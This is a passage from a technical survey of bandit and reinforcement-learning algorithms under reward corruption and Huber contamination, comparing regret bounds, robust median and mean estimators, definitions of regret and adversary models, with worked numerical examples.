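The corresponding threshold for normal rewards follows from drawing the two bell curves on top of each other. If both arms are to look the same, the common observed distribution must contain 95 per cent of each genuine curve. It must therefore be at least 0.95 times the higher of the two curves at every point. The area under the higher of two bell curves with standard deviation σ and gap Δ is 2Φ(Δ/2σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A common distribution exists as long as (1 − ε)·2Φ(Δ/2σ) is at most 1, which means

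Δ ≤ Δ_min = 2σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), in *CRIMED*, prove that this condition is exact. Δ_min is 0.132σ at ε = 0.05, 0.28σ at ε = 0.1, 0.64σ at ε = 0.2 and 1.93σ at ε = 0.4. Each value is twice the largest shift of a median, because the adversary can lower the better arm's median and raise the worse arm's.

If two arms have σ = 1 and means 0 and 0.1, the gap is below 0.132, so the adversary can give both arms the same observed distribution for the whole run. The learner can then only guess, and in at least one ordering of the arms it loses 5,000 in reward over 100,000 rounds. If the gap is 0.2, the observed medians stay in the right order, and the learner can eventually tell the arms apart.

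Altschuler and colleagues express the difficulty of a problem through an effective gap. If U(a) is the largest bias that contamination can cause in the median of arm a, and a* is the best arm, the effective gap is

Δ(a) − U(a) − U(a*).

When the effective gap is positive for every worse arm, elimination based on medians finds the best arm with probability 1 − δ after about Σ 1/(effective gap)² observations, up to logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound holds. When the effective gap is zero or negative for some arm, no algorithm succeeds with probability above ½ in the worst case, whatever the sample size.

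The bias U is larger if the adversary can make contamination more likely for some genuine values than for others, because it can then remove high rewards from the better arm as well as add low ones. When ε = 0.05, the adversary can shift an arm's median to the 45th or 55th percentile of the genuine rewards. For normal rewards, this is a shift of 0.126σ per arm, so the adversary can hide gaps of up to about 0.25σ from a learner that uses medians.

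These biases also rule out some standard algorithms. Several fast methods for finding the best arm work in many stages, and each stage may discard the best remaining arm if it keeps one nearly as good, with a smaller loss allowed each time. In a contaminated problem, each comparison includes the biases of the arms involved, which do not shrink from stage to stage. Altschuler and colleagues found that ordinary elimination adapts easily because it does not rely on a chain of near-best arms.

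If the same Q contaminates every arm, all the observed medians move, but their order stays the same apart from possible ties. So an error that affects all arms alike, such as a fault in a shared recording device, need not mislead the learner about which arm is best.

### When logarithmic regret survives

Regret can still grow logarithmically if every worse arm's gap is too large for the bias to hide. The results differ in how large the gap must be and in what they assume about the genuine rewards.

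For sub-Gaussian rewards, whose extreme values are no more common than those of a normal distribution, *What You See May Not Be What You Get* builds upper-confidence-bound algorithms on two robust means. The trimmed mean discards the most extreme observations at both ends, and the shorth mean averages the observations in the shortest interval that contains a set share of the data. Both versions have regret of order √(KT log T) when the contamination is small enough, but regret is linear when ε is fixed and the resulting bias can hide the gap between arms. Kapoor and colleagues also limit ε according to the gap Δ, requiring ε to be below Δ/σ.

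HuberUCB needs only a finite variance. It works like UCB1 with Huber's estimate in place of the average, and its confidence bonus has a part that shrinks with more pulls and a part of order βε that does not. An arm with fewer than a certain multiple of log t pulls has an infinite bonus, because robust estimates are unreliable on very small samples. For symmetric rewards, β = 4σ and ε below 0.1, the bound depends on

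Δ̃ = (p − ε)Δ − 32εσ.

If this is positive but not too large compared with σ, the number of pulls of the worse arm is at most of order (σ²/Δ̃²)·log T. The learner has to know σ and ε.

The requirement that Δ̃ be positive is demanding. At ε = 0.05, with the guaranteed value p = ¾, the gap must exceed 2.3σ. For normal rewards p is about 0.95, and 1.8σ is enough. The 32 is a product of the analysis, and Basu and colleagues' own lower bound has a much smaller constant. It applies to rewards with two possible values and involves the corrupted gap

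(1 − ε)Δ − 2εσ.

When Δ lies between 2εσ/√(1 − 2ε) and 2σ, every algorithm that does well on all problems of this class must pull the worse arm at least on the order of σ²/(corrupted gap)² · log T times. When Δ is at or below the lower limit, the adversary can make the arms identical. For two click rates symmetric around ½, this limit equals ε/(1 − ε), the gap at which contamination makes the observed means equal.

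Agrawal and colleagues settle the question for normal rewards with known variance. Their lower bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average observation gives for one distribution over another. Let kl_ε(Δ) be the smallest divergence that contamination can leave between two arms with gap Δ. For the worst contamination, any algorithm that performs well on every problem in the class must pull a worse arm at least

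log T / kl_ε(Δ)

times on average, as T grows. Without contamination and with σ = 1, the divergence is Δ²/2. With contamination, it is zero for every gap up to Δ_min. The table gives the required pulls for ε = 0.05, calculated from their formula, as multiples of log T.

| Gap Δ (σ = 1) | Clean data | 5% contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | logarithmic regret impossible |
| 0.2 | 50 | about 700 |
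| 0.5 | 8 | 22 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.9 |
| very large | near 0 | 0.38 |

Contamination multiplies the necessary exploration most when the gap is just above the threshold, by 14 at a gap of 0.2 compared with about 2 at a gap of 1. The last row shows another difference from clean data: however far apart the arms are, the learner must pull the worse arm at least log T / ((1 − 2ε) log((1 − ε)/ε)) times. This is because 5 per cent of the observations from that arm can look exactly like observations from the best one, and the learner has to rule out that the remaining 95 per cent are the false ones. Each of these pulls adds Δ to the regret, so regret eventually rises with the gap.

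Their algorithm, CRIMED, matches the lower bound exactly in the limit of large T, for any ε below ½. It first pulls every arm a number of times that grows more slowly than log T. After that, it computes each arm's median and treats the arm with the highest one as the leader. The leader's index is log N, where N is its number of pulls. For any other arm, the algorithm takes the difference between the leader's median and its own, and adds Δ_min, since contamination may have narrowed the difference by that much. With D for the result, the arm's index is

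N·kl_ε(D) + log N,

and CRIMED pulls the arm with the smallest index. A worse arm gets another pull only while its index is below the leader's, which stops being the case at about log T / kl_ε(D) pulls.

In one experiment, Agrawal and colleagues used three arms with means 0.8, 0.9 and 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and contaminated 1 per cent of the observations. False rewards were centred on 10 for the two worse arms and −20 for the best. This shifted the observed means to about 0.89, 0.99 and 0.79, so the best arm looked worst. Over 10,000 rounds, a version of the algorithm based on averages had linear regret, while CRIMED and the earlier method of Basu and colleagues had logarithmic regret. The gap of 0.1 is too small for the theorem for Basu's method to apply, so the theorem's conditions are evidently stricter than necessary.

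All these methods use ε to set their confidence intervals. Altschuler and colleagues note that an upper bound on ε is enough, but Agrawal and colleagues prove that no one can construct a valid confidence interval for the true mean without such a bound. The bound cannot be inferred from the data, because Q is arbitrary and false observations need not look unusual.

### Contexts that change every round

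In a linear contextual bandit, each round presents new actions described by feature vectors, and the mean reward is a linear function of the features with unknown weights. The gap between the best two actions varies from round to round and can be arbitrarily small, so assuming that every gap exceeds the bias would exclude most problems of interest.

Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, let nature choose the features adversarially and contaminate each round's reward with probability ε. With K actions and noise of standard deviation σ, their regret on the genuine rewards is at most of order

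εσ√(K log(1/ε))·T,

plus terms that grow more slowly than T. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and works for any fixed ε below 0.499. With ε = 0.05, σ = 0.1 and K = 10, the leading term is about 0.027 per round, leaving out the constant.

A term linear in T is unavoidable. Estimating a single mean from contaminated data is a special case of the problem, and its error is at least of order εσ. In every round, the learner can face two actions whose values differ by less than this error, so it cannot reliably tell which is better.

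The paper's main achievement is removing the range R of the expected rewards from the linear term. R can be much larger than the noise σ, for example when a robot arm's possible actions have very different but quite predictable outcomes. Chen and colleagues prove that estimators which minimise a convex loss, including Huber's, can have a mean squared prediction error of at least order ε³Rσ. Their own method achieves about ε²σ², up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the convex methods are worse once R exceeds σ/ε, which is 20σ at ε = 0.05. The new algorithm alternates between fitting by ordinary least squares and reweighting the observations to reduce the influence of suspicious ones.

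The guarantee depends on the contaminated rounds being chosen at random. Suppose there is a single feature, equal to 1 in 5 per cent of the rounds and 0 in the rest, and the unknown weight is either R or −R. Only the rounds where the feature is 1 give information about the weight. An adversary that can choose which 5 per cent of the rewards to falsify can falsify all of those, so the learner can never determine the weight's sign. If the informative rounds are evenly spaced, this attack also satisfies the prefix limit. If each round is instead contaminated independently with probability 5 per cent, about 95 per cent of the informative rewards are genuine, and the learner can soon determine the sign.

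Random timing does not help the learner if the adversary can also change the features. The adversary can then turn an uninformative round into a false informative one with the opposite sign. A fraction 0.05 × 0.95 of all rounds are genuine informative ones, and an equal fraction, 0.95 × 0.05, are uninformative ones that the adversary can convert. The two signs then appear equally often, so the learner can again only guess.

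### A fraction of the episodes

The episode is a natural unit of contamination in reinforcement learning. For example, if a chatbot learns from conversations, a hostile user controls everything that happens in their own conversation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, allow an adversary to falsify at most εT of T episodes. Within those episodes, the adversary sees each state, action, reward and next state, and may replace the reward with any number and the next state with any other state. Only the total is limited, so the adversary may falsify the first εT episodes.

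The learner's task is to output one good policy at the end. Its value is the expected sum of rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ below 1. Mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy is worth more than 1/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is an MDP on which, with probability at least ¼, it fails to find a policy within

ε/(2(1 − γ))

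of the best value, even with unlimited data. At ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99 this floor is 2.5, out of a maximum of 100.

The proof uses two MDPs that the adversary can make look alike. For example, suppose the first action determines whether the learner enters a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step or one that gives no reward. Action A reaches the rewarding state with probability 0.5. Action B reaches it with probability 0.525 in one MDP and 0.475 in the other. The adversary can make this probability look like 0.5 in both MDPs by redirecting one in forty of the episodes in which the learner takes B. Choosing the wrong action lowers the expected return by 0.025 times the value of the rewarding state, or about 2.5. A small error in a transition has a large effect because it changes the rewards for the rest of the episode.

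The known guarantees are weaker than this lower bound. Zhang and colleagues study natural policy gradient, which repeatedly adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that appears to raise its value. They assume that an action's value is a linear function of known features. If the false rewards are bounded, the unmodified method finds a policy within order √ε of the best. For unbounded false rewards, they add a filter that removes suspicious data, and the resulting policy is within order ε^(1/4) of the best. Ignoring constants and the dependence on γ, these rates are 0.22 and 0.47 at ε = 0.05, compared with 0.05 for the lower bound.

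Even so, they apply where bounds based on the number of corrupted episodes give no useful guarantee. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2019 algorithm for corrupted episodic reinforcement learning has a regret bound of order C√T when C episodes are corrupted, which is vacuous once C reaches √T. In a million episodes, that is 1,000 corrupted episodes, or 0.1 per cent. The filtered method tolerates a constant fraction of corrupted episodes and does not require ε as an input.

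## Regret on true rewards and regret on observed rewards

Several papers evaluate the learner by its total corrupted reward, which is meaningful when those rewards stay between 0 and 1 but not when they include unbounded outliers. An algorithm can do almost perfectly by this measure while losing a fixed amount of true reward in every round.

### Four scores

Let g_t(a) be the genuine reward of arm a in round t, and o_t(a) the reward after the adversary's change. The literature uses "regret" for at least four quantities.

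| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| True means | Σ_t (μ* − μ(a_t)) |
| Realised true rewards | max_a Σ_t (g_t(a) − g_t(a_t)) |
| Observed rewards | max_a Σ_t (o_t(a) − o_t(a_t)) |
| Uncorrupted rounds | the same sum as for observed rewards, over the rounds without corruption only |

Lykouris and colleagues (2018) score the learner on observed rewards. In their model, the learner both sees and earns the corrupted reward. Gupta and colleagues score the learner on true means and discuss the other three scores as alternatives.

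Regret on true means and regret on realised true rewards differ only by chance. If regret on true means is at most B and the smallest gap is Δ, the learner pulls worse arms at most B/Δ times. Chance can affect the difference between its rewards and the best arm's only in those rounds, so with probability 1 − δ, the two regrets differ by at most of order √(B log(1/δ)/Δ). For the two ads with a gap of 0.2, elimination's bound was 1,842 lost clicks. At δ = 0.01, chance adds about 206 clicks to that bound, ignoring constants. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a high-probability bound on either regret gives a similar bound on the other.

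### Two arms with swapped rewards

The gap between true and observed rewards can be far larger, as an example from Gupta and colleagues shows. One arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. In each round, the adversary tosses a fair coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads. A swap changes each reward by 1, so C∞ is T/2 on average. Whichever arm the learner pulls, it sees 0 or 1 with equal probability, so no algorithm can tell which arm is better.

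Averaged over the two possible orders of the arms, the learner pulls the worse arm in half the rounds, so its regret on true rewards is T/2. On observed rewards both arms have mean ½, so the learner's expected total equals that of either arm. It falls short only of whichever arm turns out, by chance, to have the higher observed total, and the expected shortfall is about √(T/2π). For T = 100,000, the four scores are as follows.

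| Score | Expected regret |
|---|---|
| True means | 50,000 |
| Realised true rewards | 50,000 |
| Observed rewards | 126 |
| Uncorrupted rounds | 25,000 |

Regret on observed rewards is small because the learner's gains in corrupted rounds cancel its losses in uncorrupted ones. The adversary leaves about 50,000 rounds uncorrupted. The learner pulls the worse arm in half of these and loses 25,000 compared with always pulling the better arm. In the other 50,000 rounds, the adversary makes the observed reward 0 for the better arm and 1 for the worse arm. The learner again pulls the worse arm half the time, which gains it 25,000 by the same comparison.

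Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, chooses arms at random with probabilities that grow exponentially with their estimated total rewards. For a fixed number of arms, its regret on observed rewards is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for any sequence of rewards and therefore at any level of corruption. This guarantee holds in this example too, but it is of no use to anyone who wants the true rewards.

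The adversary can obtain the same effect with a smaller budget by swapping rewards at random during the first 2C∞ rounds and then stopping. This forces a loss of about C∞ on true rewards, and half as much on the uncorrupted rounds. The earlier example with zeroed rewards forces no loss on the uncorrupted rounds, because it corrupts every round in which the learner is misled. Random swaps leave some of the early rounds uncorrupted, and the learner performs as badly in those as in the corrupted ones.

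### How far apart the scores can be

Suppose the learner is compared with a fixed arm a. Its regret on observed rewards minus its regret on realised true rewards equals

Σ_t c_t(a) − Σ_t c_t(a_t),

where c_t is the change the adversary makes. The second sum is at most C in size and the first at most C∞, so the two scores differ by at most C + C∞, which is at most 2C∞. The bound also holds when each score uses its own best arm.

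A budget C that counts corruption only on chosen actions is not enough to compare regret on true rewards with regret on observed rewards. If the learner never pulls the best arm, an adversary can lower that arm's rewards without spending any of C. Regret on observed rewards can then stop growing while regret on true rewards continues to grow.

The conversion changes a bound little when the bound already contains a term of order C∞. The bound of Gupta and colleagues, KC∞ plus the clean regret, applies to all four scores up to constant and logarithmic factors, with C∞ replaced by the number of corrupted rounds for the last score. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) gives an example from a different problem, in which the learner watches an agent's choices and infers what the agent is trying to maximise. The agent chooses badly in C of the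 rounds. The regret against the agent's best possible choices exceeds the regret against its actual choices by at most order C, and the paper treats the two definitions as equivalent for its bounds.

Whether regret is measured on true or observed rewards matters once a bound on observed regret is smaller than C∞. Converting that bound to one on true regret adds 2C∞, which is then most of the new bound.

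### The exact difference with full information

The size of this effect is clearest in prediction with expert advice. In each round the learner chooses one of N options, called experts, and then sees the losses of all of them, which lie between 0 and 1. Without corruption, the best possible regret does not grow with the number of rounds T. It is of order (log N)/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best expert and the second best.

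The Hedge algorithm chooses each expert with probability proportional to exp(−η_t L), where L is the expert's total observed loss so far and the learning rate η_t shrinks in proportion to √(log N/t). Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, proved that its regret on true losses is of order

log N/Δ + C∞.

No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, analysed Hedge with the same kind of learning rate and scored it on observed losses. The regret is then of order

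log N/Δ + √(C∞ log N/Δ),

and this too has a matching lower bound. Neither result requires the learner to know C∞ or Δ.

With 148 experts and a gap of 0.05, log N/Δ is 100. Over ten million rounds, the two rates without constants are as follows.

| C∞ | Regret on observed losses | Regret on true losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 416 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 10,100 |
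| 100,000 | 3,262 | 100,100 |

The rates for observed and true regret agree up to a constant until C∞ exceeds log N/Δ. Beyond that point, a tenfold increase in corruption multiplies the observed regret by about three and the true regret by ten.

The attack in Ito's lower bound accounts for both figures at C∞ = 10,000. The adversary reduces the gap from 0.05 to 0.005 and keeps it there for 200,000 rounds, which uses 0.045 of its budget per round, or 9,000 in total. Finding the best of 148 experts at a gap of 0.005 takes about log N/0.005², or 200,000, rounds. Each wrong choice in that time adds 0.005 to regret on observed losses, for a total of about 1,000, and 0.05 to regret on true losses, for a total of about 10,000. An adversary that removed the gap completely would cause as much regret on true losses but none on observed losses, since all the experts would then look equally good.

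Ito's bound on observed losses is also the stronger result. Since √(xy) is at most (x + y)/2, the bound is at most of order log N/Δ + C∞, and adding 2C∞ to convert it to true losses gives the rate of Amir and colleagues. The reverse conversion gives only log N/Δ + C∞ for observed losses, without Ito's square root. Ito regards the sharper bound as the first theoretical evidence that Hedge withstands corruption better than Follow-the-Leader, which always picks the expert with the smallest observed total loss.

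Even the additive rate on true losses depends on details of the algorithm. Amir and colleagues compared Hedge with a close variant derived from online mirror descent. Hedge applies the current learning rate to all of an expert's past losses. The variant multiplies each loss by the learning rate from the round in which it arrived, so early losses permanently count for more. The two have nearly the same guarantee on clean data. But an adversary that reverses the order of two experts in the first C∞ rounds can force the variant to lose on the order of C∞/Δ instead of C∞, unless the learning rate is tuned to the corruption or the gap. With C∞ = 10,000 and Δ = 0.05, that is 200,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. In their simulations, the variant did better than Hedge without corruption and much worse with it.

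### Why the square root appears

The square root comes from an argument that Zimmert and Seldin developed for bandits. Ito's version for experts is shorter. Let O be the expected regret on observed losses, D the expected regret on true losses, and P the expected number of rounds in which the learner picks an expert other than the truly best one.

A version of Hedge with adaptive learning rates satisfies, apart from small terms,

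O ≤ √(A·P), with A = 16 log N.

This holds for any sequence of losses. The bound depends on how much the experts' losses vary under the learner's own probabilities, and that variation disappears as the learner concentrates on a single expert. Each wrong choice costs at least Δ on true losses, so P ≤ D/Δ. The conversion between the scores gives D ≤ O + 2C∞. Together,

O ≤ √((A/Δ)(O + 2C∞)).

The regret now appears on both sides, which is why Zimmert and Seldin call the property self-bounding. Solving for O gives

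O ≤ A/Δ + √(2C∞·A/Δ).

In the example with log N/Δ = 100 and C∞ = 10,000, A/Δ is 1,600 and the bound on observed regret is about 7,300. Adding 2C∞ gives a bound of about 27,300 on regret for true losses. Roughly, corruption can keep the learner on worse experts for C∞/Δ extra rounds, but the learner's observed regret grows only with the square root of C∞/Δ.

In a bandit, the learner sees only one loss per round, so it has to keep exploring. Zimmert and Seldin's Tsallis-INF algorithm plays each arm with a probability that falls with the square of the arm's estimated extra loss. In round t, it plays a worse arm with gap Δ with probability w of about 1/(Δ²t), which is just enough exploration for logarithmic regret. The algorithm's regret bound sums terms of order √(w/t) over all rounds and worse arms.

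The conversion between scores also implies that O is at least Σ Δ(a)·w, summed over rounds and worse arms, minus 2C∞. Zimmert and Seldin subtract λ times this inequality from the regret bound, for some λ between 0 and 1. Each round and arm then contributes at most

2√(w/t) − λΔw ≤ 1/(λΔt),

whatever w is. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T. Writing S for Σ log T/Δ(a), the total is of order S/λ + λC∞. With little corruption the best choice is λ = 1, which leaves the clean regret S. With more corruption the best λ is about √(S/C∞), and the bound becomes √(C∞·S). The parameter λ occurs only in the proof, so the algorithm does not need to know C∞.

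Suppose there are nine worse arms with a gap of 0.1, a million rounds and C∞ = 10,000. Then S is 1,243, and the corruption term is about 3,526 without constants. Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, sharpened the logarithm in it from log T to

log((K − 1)T / (C∞ Σ 1/Δ(a))).

In the example, this is 2.3 instead of 13.8, and the corruption term falls to about 1,439. When C∞ reaches 100,000, the term is of order √((K − 1)T), or 3,000, which matches the guarantee for completely arbitrary rewards. Ito's lower bound for bandits with equal gaps, K/Δ + √(C∞K/Δ), shows that the dependence on corruption is optimal up to a factor logarithmic in T.

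The bound for Tsallis-INF is of order S + C∞ when converted to true rewards. It avoids the factor K in the bound of Gupta and colleagues, even though the learner does not know the budget. However, it holds only in expectation, while theirs holds with high probability. Zimmert and Seldin also had to assume that a single arm was best before corruption, a restriction that Ito removed in separate work.

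For observed rewards, a bound on expected regret can conceal large losses in individual runs, so a learner that has only one run cannot rely on it. The square-root bound compares the learner's expected total with that of one fixed arm, which lets runs with negative regret offset runs with large regret. Lykouris and colleagues proved that for any algorithm whose clean regret is of order log T/Δ and any constant x > 0, some attack with corruption of order T^x causes observed-reward regret of order T^x with constant probability.

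If a fixed share of the data is false, C∞ is proportional to T. The bound on observed-reward regret is then of order √(T log T), while true regret can be linear in T. Zimmert and Seldin leave open whether Tsallis-INF keeps logarithmic regret when corruption never removes more than half of any gap. They acknowledge that their earlier proof that it does was wrong. Beyond bandits and experts, *Accelerated Rates between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* (2023) extends Ito's type of bound to general convex losses, again with regret measured on the corrupted data.

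### Choosing a score

Regret should be measured on observed rewards if the corruption changes what the learner earns, and on true rewards if it changes only what the learner sees. Ito illustrates this with expert advice. If an expert's prediction is itself corrupted, a learner that follows it suffers the corrupted loss, which is also the loss it observes. If the prediction was sound and only the learner's record of it is wrong, the learner suffers the true loss. Miscounted mites and misread sensors are examples of the second case.

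Lykouris and colleagues illustrated their 2018 model with examples that suit each kind of regret. Building work next to a restaurant makes diners' visits worse, so a platform that sent them there has served them badly. Their lower ratings misrepresent the restaurant's usual quality but describe those visits accurately, so observed rewards measure the platform's performance correctly. A competitor's fake review does not change the quality of the restaurant's meals. If it leads the platform to recommend a worse restaurant, observed rewards do not record the loss.

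For click fraud, Gupta and colleagues argue that only the uncorrupted rounds should count. A page view by a bot has no potential customer behind it, so the platform neither gains from a fake click nor loses a real one by showing the wrong ad. Computing regret from the true means would count a loss for a visitor who never existed. If someone tampers with the click records of genuine visitors, every round has a real customer, and scoring by true rewards is appropriate. Similarly, for recommendations to a population that includes malicious users, Amir and colleagues measure performance on the users who are not malicious.

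If the adversary sees the true rewards before acting, it can corrupt mainly the rounds in which the best arm did well. Regret counted only over uncorrupted rounds then understates that arm's advantage. The distortion is at most the number of corrupted rounds, because each round contributes at most 1 to the regret.

A regret bound on observed rewards can still be useful when true rewards matter, but only after adding 2C∞. In the example with 148 experts, this term adds little to the bound if C∞ is around 100, but accounts for most of the resulting bound if C∞ is 10,000.

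### A benchmark for each corrupted episode

In reinforcement learning, the same conversion holds if the adversary changes only losses. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) defines the corruption level as the expected sum, over all steps and episodes, of the largest change to the loss of any state-action pair. Because the transitions are unchanged, a policy's expected loss in an episode changes by at most the sum of these largest changes over the episode's steps. True and observed regret against any fixed policy therefore differ by at most twice the corruption level.

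Corrupted transitions also change which states the learner reaches, so there is no list of genuine rewards from the same trajectory to compare with. In their paper on episodic reinforcement learning, Lykouris and colleagues instead evaluate policies in the process that was actually in force. Let V_t(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the rewards and transitions of episode t, corrupted or not. Their regret is

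Σ_t (max_π V_t(π) − V_t(π_t)),

where π_t is the learner's policy. The benchmark knows the process of each episode in advance, though not the random draws, and may use a different policy every time.

In the news site example from the first section, showing the quiz always adds 0.2 to the regret if regret is computed from the normal process. The benchmark of Lykouris and colleagues gives a different result in an episode where the adversary makes the article engage fewer readers. The article is then worth only 0.5 and the quiz is still worth 0.54, so showing the quiz adds no regret and showing the article adds 0.04.

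To convert between the scores, let C be the number of corrupted episodes. In all the others, V_t is the value under the normal process. In a corrupted episode the learner can lose at most H, since there are H steps with rewards of at most 1. The regret is therefore at most

Σ_t (V* − V(π_t)) + CH,

where V and V* are the learner's value and the best value under the normal process. Lykouris and colleagues use this to compare the learner directly with V* in the rest of their analysis.

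The term CH is unavoidable for this benchmark. Suppose the learner's actions have no effect on the next state, so that an episode consists of H separate bandit problems. The adversary sees the learner's probabilities and, at each step of the first C episodes, assigns reward 1 to the least likely action and 0 to every other. With two actions, the learner receives at most ½ per step on average, while the benchmark is 1 per step. For H = 10 and C = 1,000, the learner therefore falls short of the benchmark by at least 5,000 on average over those episodes.

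Exp3 avoids a loss of this kind on observed rewards only because its benchmark is one arm for the whole run. If the adversary keeps changing which arm it rewards, no single arm gets all the added reward. A benchmark that changes with each episode can get all of it, so measuring regret on observed rewards no longer removes the regret that grows linearly with corruption.

In *Constrained Online Two-stage Stochastic Optimization* (Jiang, 2023), the learner makes one decision before seeing each period's data and one after, subject to limits on long-run averages. Here too, the learner's and the benchmark's costs are both computed after corruption, but the benchmark knows each period's distribution and can adapt to it. With W corrupted periods, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order W. Jiang's algorithm has regret of order W + √T.

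## Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

The damage an adversary can do with a given amount of corruption also depends on what it knows. Some facts are fixed before the run begins, such as the learner's algorithm and the true means of the arms. Others depend on random events during the run: the learner's earlier actions and their rewards, the current round's genuine rewards, and the probabilities with which the learner will draw its next action.

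A regret guarantee holds for every attack, including the one an adversary would choose if it knew the algorithm and the mean rewards, so the guarantee doesn't need to mention that knowledge. It does need to state what the adversary can learn during the run. An oblivious adversary learns nothing during the run, while an adaptive adversary sees at least the earlier rounds. An adaptive adversary that knows the algorithm can usually compute the learner's action probabilities as well, unless the learner keeps some of its past random choices secret.

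Di and Gu state the limit on an adaptive adversary as a condition on probabilities. Given the whole history and the adversary's own random choices, the learner's next action must still follow the learner's sampling distribution. The adversary may know the probability of each action but has no other advance information about which one the learner will draw.

*Adversarial Bandit Optimization with Globally Bounded Perturbations to Linear Losses* (Cheng, Hatano and Takimoto, 2026) studies linear losses with added perturbations under an oblivious adversary, which fixes every loss function before play. The table compares this model with others.

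| Model | Earlier rounds | This round's genuine rewards | Learner's probabilities | Current action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | no | no | no | only through a function fixed in advance |
| Altschuler and colleagues, oblivious | no | no | no | no |
| Altschuler and colleagues, prescient or malicious | genuine rewards of all rounds, including later ones | yes | no | no |
| Lykouris and colleagues (2018) | yes | yes, for all arms | yes | no |
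| Gupta and colleagues | yes | yes, for all arms | yes, from the history | no |
| Chen and colleagues, contextual bandits | yes | no | not needed | yes |
| Di and Gu | yes | yes, for the chosen action | yes | yes |

Within one model, different parts of the environment can depend on different information. In the contextual bandits of Chen and colleagues, the true loss distributions are fixed in advance, nature chooses each context based on the history, and the adversary picks a false loss after seeing the action. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) describes a model in which the adversary may know the learner's policy and the whole past, but must choose a corruption for every available action before the learner draws its action.

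### Three adversaries for contaminated data

Altschuler and colleagues distinguish three adversaries under Huber's model, in which a false value replaces a genuine reward with probability ε.

The oblivious adversary chooses the distributions of the false values in advance. The coin flip that decides whether a false value replaces the genuine reward is independent of that reward, and rounds are independent of each other. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) also defines obliviousness by independence between rounds. Ordinary recording errors fit this description.

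The prescient adversary chooses the false values after seeing every genuine reward and every coin, past and future, but it cannot influence the coins. This could happen if all the data already exist and someone with access to them tampers with the records before the learner receives them.

The malicious adversary can also link the coins to the genuine rewards, as long as each reward is still replaced with overall probability ε. Altschuler and colleagues give the example of a hacker who works harder to alter some records than others, depending on their values.

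The two ads with click rates 0.6 and 0.4 show what each adversary can do to an average. With ε = 0.05, the click rates that the learner observes in the long run can move this far:

| Adversary | Lowest rate for A | Highest rate for B | Smallest remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Prescient | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Malicious | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Forty per cent of the oblivious adversary's replacements on A have no effect, because those showings produced no click. The prescient adversary knows which replacements will have no effect but cannot move them elsewhere. The malicious adversary replaces only clicks on A and only non-clicks on B. For T = 100,000, this selection raises the bound on elimination's regret from 3,759 lost clicks to 7,368.

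Foresight does not help an adversary much against a median either. False values do the most damage when they lie beyond all the genuine ones, and an adversary can place them there without seeing any rewards by choosing enormous numbers. A prescient adversary can also see which way chance has moved the genuine median and push it further in that direction, but this advantage shrinks as the sample grows.

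Altschuler and colleagues prove the same error bound for both. With n observations and probability 1 − δ, the observed median lies between the genuine quantiles at

½ ± [ε/(2(1 − ε)) + √(2 log(2/δ)/n)].

Against a malicious adversary, the first term in the brackets becomes ε and the 2/δ becomes 3/δ. For normal rewards with ε = 0.05, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the largest error is about 0.092σ in the oblivious and prescient cases and 0.153σ in the malicious case. Most of the error in each case is the bias that more data cannot remove.

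The upper bounds on the number of observations hold against the prescient adversary, and the lower bounds hold against the oblivious one. These bounds match up to a logarithmic factor, so the adversary's foresight does not make finding the best arm substantially harder.

The malicious adversary's advantage comes from selecting rewards by their value, and a budget on the size of changes largely removes that advantage. Suppose an adversary wants to lower A's click rate from 0.6 to 0.5. If it cannot see the clicks, it has to overwrite one showing in six with "no click". If it can see them, it can overwrite only clicks, and one showing in ten is enough. In both cases one showing in ten actually changes, so the adversary needs the same budget, an average of 0.1 per round.

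### When the amount of corruption is random

An adaptive adversary can decide how much to corrupt as the run unfolds, so the total may differ from run to run. Suppose it attacks only if the learner's opening draws are unusually unlucky, which happens in 1 per cent of runs, and then uses 1,000 units. Under the fixed limit of Lykouris and colleagues, this counts as a budget of 1,000. The bound of Gupta and colleagues on expected regret,

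K·E[C∞] + Σ log²(KT)/Δ(a) up to constants,

contains only the average corruption, which is 10.

They convert a high-probability bound into this one by setting the failure probability to 1/T. Regret in a failed run is at most T, so failures add at most 1 to the average regret. The argument relies on the bound being proportional to C∞. If a bound contains the square of the corruption, its average depends on E[C²], which is 10,000 in this example, rather than on the square of the average corruption, which is 100.

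Random corruption also affects how a learner that chooses arms at random can prove its averages are reliable. Suppose a stage lasts 10,000 rounds, the learner pulls an arm with probability 0.1 in each, and the adversary changes that arm's rewards by 500 units in total. About 50 units should reach the learner. If the adversary fixed the changes in advance, the amount that reaches the learner is a sum of independent terms, so Bernstein's inequality shows that it is at most 73 units with probability 99 per cent.

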